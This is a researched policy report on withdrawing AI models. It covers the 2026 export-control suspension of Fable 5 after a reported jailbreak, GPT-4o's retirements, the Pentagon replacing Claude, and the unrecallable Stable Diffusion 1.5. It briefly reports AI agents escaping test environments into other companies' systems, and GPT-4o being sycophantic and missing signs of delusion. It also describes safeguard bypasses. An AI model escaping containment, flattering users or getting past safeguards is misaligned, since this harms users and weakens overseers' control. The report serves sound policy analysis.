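Lutnick's letter did not explain why he considered the restrictions necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way to bypass the model's safeguards) and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that the government had then acted reluctantly.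 IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

Anthropic says the reported findings were not dangerous. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software weaknesses. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one weakness. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models.

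Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask, and that models need to be able to answer them. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer both sides had chosen, but most commentators had not seen the report.

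These tests and opinions covered only what Amazon's researchers obtained, but officials were also worried about what else the model could do. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone had got past part of them within days. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

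But the government did not hold Anthropic to a standard that would remove this worry. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic considers this impossible with current methods, and many security experts agree. The government lifted the controls, despite the risk that other jailbreaks exist, after Anthropic had blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation, including earlier access to new models for official testers. Officials may have valued the cooperation more than the classifier.

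Amazon's report may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had also fought with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied that earlier disputes were behind the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

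Withdrawing one model does not remove an ability that other models also have. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who wanted the results in Amazon's report could have got them from GPT-5.5 on the day Fable 5 went offline. An order to OpenAI could have taken GPT-5.5 offline too, but people who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 would have kept their copies. Withdrawal makes more sense for abilities that only Mythos has, because it can delay attackers until another developer catches up, though it also takes those abilities away from defenders.

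Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that produces only what weaker models already provide would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could have given both sides a common basis for their arguments on 12 June. But the companies drafting it also sell models or access to them, so governments would have reason to check the scores themselves.

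### The response compared with a 2023 plan

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five kinds, and three of them occurred in this case.

| Kind of correction | What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Restrict certain users | The directive required licences for foreign nationals; from 26 June listed organisations could use Mythos 5 |
| Limit how often people use the model | No such limit in response to the jailbreak |
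| Restrict abilities or features | The new classifier blocked more requests about cybersecurity |
| Forbid certain uses | No new prohibition announced |
| Shut down the model | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend using mild corrections readily and keeping shutdown for severe cases, because false alarms harm users and developers. In June 2026 the shutdown came first, partly because Anthropic could not carry out the restriction on users, and a milder correction, a classifier, later replaced it. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that such restrictions may require a provider to know who its customers are, which is especially hard when people use a model through another company's app.

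They divide the response to an incident into four stages, starting with preparation. Anthropic had done some preparation. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others, and it had told the government about the release several times, according to a source close to the company. But the two sides had not agreed on a threshold for withdrawing the model. Anthropic later acknowledged that the industry had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

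The second stage is monitoring and analysis. The warning came from outside researchers, whom O'Brien and colleagues list among the useful sources of information. The analysis went badly because Anthropic and the government read the same report and disagreed about whether it described an emergency. The plan is designed for cases where the developer decides how severe an incident is and then informs the authorities, so it is little help when the authorities overrule the developer within a day.

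In the third stage, execution, the developer first contains the danger and then removes its cause. O'Brien and colleagues expect the second step to take longer because it may require changes to the model and new tests. Sacks said the government had offered Anthropic a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model. If the deadline was really 90 minutes, Anthropic had time to withdraw the model temporarily but hardly enough to repair and test it. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

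O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to keep a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. On 12 June Anthropic exempted nobody. Without a licence, it could not lawfully keep foreign staff at its partners connected, and it had no quick way to identify them. The list of 26 June restored access for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which is roughly what they recommend, but two weeks late. Customers could fall back to Opus 4.8 at once, but they had to make the switch themselves.

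The last stage, recovery and follow-up, was the most complete. Anthropic repaired the safeguards, had CAISI test them and published an account of the incident. It also opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks and planned a team to watch for reports around the clock. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that providers consider refunds or other compensation. Anthropic did not announce refunds in its account.

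### Who can order a withdrawal

A government needs a legal power to make a provider withdraw a hosted model. In this case, the US government used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

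The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services.

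However, the department could use these powers only by treating API access as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had this power in June. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech's lawsuit asks a court to strike down the directive, but the court may never rule on its legality now that the controls are gone.

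Members of Congress from both parties questioned the department's approach. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. The government's new process, under which companies can share models up to 30 days before release, is voluntary mostly in name, because Kessler also warned companies that do not follow it that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

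The European Union has a more explicit power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". *Article 93* allows the Commission's AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce a risk that affects the whole Union, the Commission can make that promise binding. The Commission can request measures against such a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern, but the article does not attach this condition to a request for withdrawal.

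A provider cannot safely ignore the requests described in the article. The Associated Press reports in KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission can fine companies or cut off their access to the EU market. A withdrawal limited to Europe would be easier to carry out than a ban on foreign nationals, because a provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI has already blocked users in Italy this way.

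The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but so far it has mainly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned the safety of advanced models and how providers monitor them after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

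On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission learns of a dangerous model only after the press does, its power to have the model withdrawn may be of little use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" until then, so it had not yet asked either company to withdraw a model.

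## The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025, users protested and the company brought the model back within days. In February 2026, users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The two episodes help test whether people can depend on a hosted model so much that its provider can no longer withdraw it.

### The removal that OpenAI reversed

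GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Most users lost the old model at once, but Enterprise subscribers kept it, and OpenAI told VentureBeat it had no plans to retire older models from the API.

Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI reversed the decision. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while a Gizmodo article quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* describes 72 hours of revolt before it. Only paying users got GPT-4o back. OpenAI later said that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026).

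In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it routed sensitive conversations to other models even when the user had chosen the restored GPT-4o. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it in the conversations they wanted it for.

### Two weeks' notice and the 0.1%

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Its reasons were that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users kept their old conversations, but newer models generated the new replies.

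It is unclear how many people 0.1% represents, because OpenAI did not say whether it was a share of daily or weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* gives 800,000, which is 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. Daily users are the more natural choice for a daily figure, but 100 million may be too low, since it would mean that only one weekly user in eight opened ChatGPT on a given day. The real number could lie anywhere between the two estimates. The number of people who used GPT-4o at least once a week would be higher, because a daily count misses those who didn't use it that day.

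The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if they could. Only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. OpenAI had caused much of the fall in use by changing the default and taking GPT-4o away from free users.

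### Companions, working habits and software

Some people treated GPT-4o as a companion. Others had built their working habits around it, and developers had built software on it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first two groups through 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Both figures include the 6% of posts that expressed attachment and reliance.

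One user, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Such users had learned which prompts worked and built routines around the answers. Another, who had named the model Rui, did not see a more capable successor as a replacement and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments from Japanese users, one of whom cried all morning and asked for the option to choose the earlier model again.

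Lai also examined why personal grievances turned into demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. The link to rights was strongest in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but only 31 posts used them. The result suggests that people objected partly to how OpenAI made the change. But it is weak evidence that losing choice led people to demand rights, because complaining of having no choice is already close to claiming a right.

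Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
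| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Both studies found attachment more often than dependence on GPT-4o for work. They explain what the protesters wanted, but they cannot show how common each kind of dependence was among all users. People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, and someone who is grieving may post more than someone whose spreadsheet routine has stopped working. Lai studied posts from 381 accounts and Wu studied posts from 6,270. Even the lower estimate of GPT-4o's daily users in 2026 is about 16 times Wu's number.

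OpenAI could hardly have offered the most attached users an equivalent replacement, because it had deliberately reduced some of what they missed. It had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy users might cope well with the loss, while others could grieve as they would for a friend. Neither Lai nor Wu measured effects on users' health.

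Developers had more practical problems. Some had fine-tuned a model by training it further on their own examples. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the shutdowns of 2026, one customer objected to losing models that people had spent a lot of time adjusting. Another complained that the newer version of a speech model did not follow instructions properly, and moved to a different provider.

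### Who got more time

OpenAI gave these groups very different amounts of notice.

| Use of GPT-4o | Announced end of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None for most users |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API alias for the version in ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| Custom GPTs of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 | At most 9 weeks |
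| API snapshot of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | About 6 months |
| API snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs for seven weeks after it disappeared from ordinary chats. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions and files.

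It is reasonable to give API developers more notice than ChatGPT users, because a program that requests a missing model stops working, while a person in ChatGPT still gets an answer from the successor. But the people most attached to GPT-4o mainly used ChatGPT, so they got the least notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some tried to recreate the model through the API. They could not keep the version they knew for long, because the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which followed the version in ChatGPT, ended four days after the ChatGPT retirement. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that later version, so the remaining API customers were using a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

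### Whether users can stop a withdrawal

The events of August 2025 partly support the claim that a popular model can reach a point where too many people rely on it for its developer to withdraw it. Within days, protesters got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT, where it stayed for another six months. But the protests only delayed its retirement. By February 2026, OpenAI had newer models that it considered adequate replacements, and few people still chose GPT-4o.

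A provider can also reduce users' dependence on a model before withdrawing it. In August OpenAI changed the default and removed the old model on the same day. If it had changed only the default, most people would probably have moved to GPT-5 without doing anything, and OpenAI could have seen who still chose GPT-4o and why. It ended up with roughly this arrangement after the protests. This gradual approach suits an outdated model but takes too long if the model is dangerous.

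Of the cases in this report, GPT-4o also comes closest to a risky model that a provider kept running because users wanted it. Before restoring it, OpenAI admitted in a statement quoted by Willison that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon, according to Wu. Some of the harm alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI dates from the extra six months, including the advice that Bowen Wan's parents say GPT-4o gave her about stopping her seizure medication.

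But one employee's opinion doesn't establish how OpenAI as a company assessed the model's safety. OpenAI had described the model's failures as isolated instances, and it redirected some sensitive conversations to other models. The record shows that it restored a model with acknowledged weaknesses partly because customers asked for it, but not that it offered GPT-4o while believing the model was too dangerous to offer. Internal documents could settle the question if the lawsuits make them public.

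### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense had a harder task in 2026, when it had to replace Claude in military systems even though the model still worked. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Ma (2026) reported on 27 February, in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, that President Trump had ordered the government to stop using the company's products and given the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

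According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks until shortly before the order. A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude there, said that installing a different model was simple. The surrounding work takes much longer, because the replacement has to pass security reviews and engineers have to disconnect Claude from each system separately. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

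Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) also reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, because some of its workflows were made with Claude Code. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

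Technical problems caused only part of the delay. Some staff deliberately put off replacing Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Estimates from contractors and users may also exaggerate the difficulty, since the contractors get paid for such work and the users wanted to keep Claude.

A Pentagon memo permitted exemptions beyond the six months for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risks.

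Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 11 September, slightly more than six months after the order, the department was still preparing to move its last classified work off Claude by October. The department later told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* puts this eight months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The change therefore took longer than Trump ordered but less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated for certification. None of these accounts gives a total cost.

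This is good evidence that a large organisation can replace a deeply embedded model in under a year if it has to. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies, because Claude, unlike Fable 5, kept running while customers prepared to replace it. The military was using Claude to support operations in Iran, and in March Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that even starting the transition would take more than a month. If Anthropic had discovered a dangerous fault in Claude that month, the Pentagon would have had to choose between relying on a faulty model and doing the work without it.

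A hurried replacement could also cause errors, even if the new model is better on average. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check, and Kahn worries that they will look for Claude's typical mistakes and miss those of its successor.

### Notice, overlap and fallbacks

OpenAI now promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons, which lets it withdraw a dangerous model quickly. ChatGPT users got two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, far less than developers usually get.

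OpenAI does not always seem to follow the policy. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down the last GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, only three months later. The snapshots do not appear to be specialised variants or previews, and OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason in its list of retirements. GPT-5, on the same list, got the full six months' notice.

Advance notice lets customers test the successor while the old model is still available, but it does little for people who don't want a successor at all. Posts using #keep4o peaked in February 2026, around the retirement that OpenAI had announced in advance. This does not prove that the notice failed, because the protesters had organised by then and 15 days was short notice.

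A provider that keeps a retired model's weights can bring the model back. OpenAI could reverse its retirement of GPT-4o in August 2025 because it still had the model and was already serving it to other customers. But customers can't use stored weights until the provider runs them again. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Developers have to arrange this with OpenAI's sales team, so it is unlikely to help someone with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

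Lai suggests archives, optional access to older models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These might make a retirement easier for attached users, though the study did not test them. Continued access to the old model would also preserve any harmful behavior, so it suits an old but safe model better than an unsafe one.

An organisation that needs to switch models quickly must have a fallback ready in advance. At the Pentagon, installing another model was the easy part, but the reviews and rebuilding took months. A second model that had already passed those reviews, and that staff had practised using, could have taken over some of the work much sooner, though the Pentagon would have had to pay for two systems and test both after every major update. By March 2026 it was working to install several companies' models.

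## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other open weights that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because the model ran on servers it controlled. Nobody can do the same to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022 that makes images from written descriptions. The company that published it deleted the download page in 2024, but people had already made copies, which have since been downloaded millions of times.

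Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion model in August 2022. The New York company Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The training images came from parts of LAION-5B, the nonprofit LAION's list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web.

### What Stanford found and what was withdrawn

On 20 December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. The researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so they did not have to view the material themselves (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Thiel (Hendrix,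 2023), names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a model trained on the dataset.

The published counts differ because they measure different things. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images. Stanford had validated 1,008 links as live, according to LAION (2024). LAION later checked its list against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION treats that total as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead.

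It is unclear how much these images added to the model's abilities. They made up a tiny fraction of the dataset, and Fortune notes that researchers had thought image models produced abuse material only by combining what they had learned from legal pictures. If models can also produce it that way, removing the illegal images from a dataset would not be enough to make the next model safe.

LAION and Runway took three steps in response to the report or in the months after it.

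| Date | Step | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | LAION withdrew its dataset | Copies of the dataset and models already trained on it |
| 29 August 2024 | Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page | Copies of the model |
| 30 August 2024 | LAION published a cleaned dataset | The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

Removing a download page closes one source of new copies. Correcting a dataset helps people who train models later, but a finished model no longer uses its training data, so the correction doesn't change it. A recall would have to disable or replace every copy of the model, and neither LAION nor Runway could do that.

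Even the download page stayed up for eight months after the report. The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) dates its removal to 29 August. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. According to ABC News' article of the same title, the researcher David Evan Harris had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question influenced the removal, though Runway did not say so.

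### Copies after the takedown

By 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, someone had put the model back on Hugging Face under a different account. The new page showed 3.77 million monthly downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) also reports more than 3 million downloads a month for the model.

The download count doesn't measure the number of users, because one program may fetch the same files many times and a copy passed from one person to another isn't counted. The figures also begin months after the takedown, so they can't be used to judge whether it reduced use. They do show that the model remained easy to get and that a lot of software still fetched it.

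The takedown broke programs that looked for the model at its old address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others to use a different copy. In July 2025, aki0327 posted *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* after being unable to open the page to accept the model's licence, and another user supplied the address of the copy. People got the same model back by changing one address, whereas customers who lost Fable 5 had to switch to a different model.

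Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers an exact copy of Runway's original file, with the same hash. In August 2026 Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, a mirror of the deleted page, was still online. Someone had also converted the re-uploaded weights for another software library and published the result on Hugging Face.

### Why a safer version does not repair the old one

A new version of an open-weight model is a separate file, so releasing it doesn't change the copies people already have. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that a new version helps only if the people who build on the model choose to adopt it. Some users may not want the fix. For example, those who disliked the heavier filtering in later Stable Diffusion models had a reason to stay with 1.5.

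The developer also has no list of people to warn. LAION had the same problem with its dataset and could only post a notice asking everyone who held a copy to delete or clean it. Later, it let them clean their copies by comparing them with the new version. LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless links so that the comparison wouldn't reveal which ones were illegal.

A model is harder to clean than a list, because its weights contain no entry for each training image that a holder could delete. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. People who hold the weights can also remove any safeguards a developer adds.

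Open weights protect users from a shared bad update, but separate copies do not prevent a monoculture. Tse and colleagues point out that if many applications build on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the applications built on it. There is no central repair, so each developer has to find out about the flaw and fix it separately.

### What the evidence says about the risk

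Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. If a provider withdraws a hosted model because of a dangerous ability, an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw may offer something similar within a year. These estimates are of general capability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

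The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and add-ons, and found that 33,804 (15%) were designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Not all of these were for making sexual images, but they show how much people can build on a model after its developer releases it.

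BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These figures don't measure actual misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety.

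Developers publish little about how their models behave after tampering. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the model before release to see what it could do if someone maliciously retrained it. People were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month. Testing before release matters more for an open model because the developer cannot recall the weights afterward.

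The risk an open release adds depends on what people could do without it. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that openness should be judged by this "marginal" risk. By this measure, withholding Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 would probably have achieved more than deleting its page in 2024, because by then people had other open image models. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 edition's view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

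Tse and colleagues also argue that few people can misuse the very largest open models, because running and retraining them takes expensive hardware and expertise. They leave loss of control over AI out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The hardware argument is weaker for small models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that volunteers soon built simple interfaces and ready-made workflows for Stable Diffusion, which let people without technical skills use it.

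### Why people want a copy of their own

An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic cannot reach a downloaded model. An order to the developer cannot switch off the copy overnight, the way one switched off Fable 5, and the copy has no retirement date. The user decides when to change models and can keep the old one running while testing the next for as long as necessary. Many GPT-4o users wanted this control, but OpenAI would not give it to them.

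A fixed copy also lets people repeat old work. Comfy-Org keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly so that people can test old models. A scientist who published results with it in 2022 can still run the same weights, and a critic can check the results. With a hosted model, both would depend on the provider to keep that version available. But Tse and colleagues note that nobody can repeat the training itself without the data and the code.

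Open models also have practical benefits. A hospital could keep patient records on its own computers, and a team could use the model without a reliable internet connection. People can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that security staff can inspect and run such a model on their own systems during an attack, without relying on a few providers. The Fable 5 suspension strengthens this argument because it cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems.

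Openness also helps outsiders find faults. Stanford's discovery is an example, because Thiel could search LAION-5B only after LAION had published it. Publishing a model's weights without the data would not have been enough. LAION argues that public inspection makes datasets safer, and points out that the developers of many well-known models, both closed and open-weight, keep their training data secret. Nobody outside those companies could have searched that data the same way.

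Outsiders who find a problem may not report it in the most useful way. LAION complains that it heard about the Stanford findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. An earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner. It took the dataset down as soon as it knew, and child-protection organisations then helped it repair the dataset.

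These benefits give users strong reasons to want their own copies, but the main victims of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are people other than its users. A company whose model gives bad advice can replace it, but a person who appears in a fake sexual image has no say over which model the image's creator runs. Having a copy outside the provider's control protects users from the provider's mistakes, but it also lets people who intend harm keep using the old version after the provider releases a fix.

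### Partial substitutes for recall

Only measures that shape the weights before publication stay with every copy. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that one such filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

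Casper and colleagues, however, cite a test in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole technical subjects, such as dangerous biology, than for general tendencies, such as toxic language. Even a model that has learned nothing about a subject may answer questions about it when given a textbook. For images, Cretu and seven colleagues (2025) tested whether removing all pictures of children from the training data would prevent a model from generating abuse material. Using a harmless stand-in for such material, they found that current tools miss some of the pictures and that leaving even a small share of them in greatly weakens the protection.

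Staged access gives a developer time to find faults before it publishes weights that it cannot recall. It might first offer the model through an API, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing serious turns up. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access so that they can test what the model does after someone alters it. Stability AI ran a beta test, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no report that the testers had looked for sexual images made without consent. Trials can miss faults that nobody looks for, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o.

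Registration can give a publisher a partial list of who has its dataset. LAION now asks people who download its cleaned dataset to give their affiliation and agree to use it for research. If LAION finds another fault, it can write to them, but it can't reach people who got the dataset from someone else, and registered users may ignore the message.

A company that sells a product built on an open model may obey the model's licence to avoid a lawsuit, but an anonymous user has little reason to. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. The converted copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also carries the original licence, but that cannot stop anyone from running the file.

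Sites that distribute models can reach more people. Thiel called for models trained on the abuse images to be withdrawn, and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn made a similar recommendation in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, published by Partnership on AI. The publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.5 deleted its own page, but Hugging Face went on hosting other people's copies. The download figures are therefore weak evidence of what a determined effort by the site could achieve. Hugging Face could block files with the same hash as the original, although converted or altered copies would get past that check.

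In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment companies, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed them. Users organised an archive, and more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the 33,804 models counted in the earlier survey. The two counts may not cover the same models, and more copies could exist elsewhere, but the comparison suggests that the ban made many of them harder to find, even though it could not remove them from circulation.

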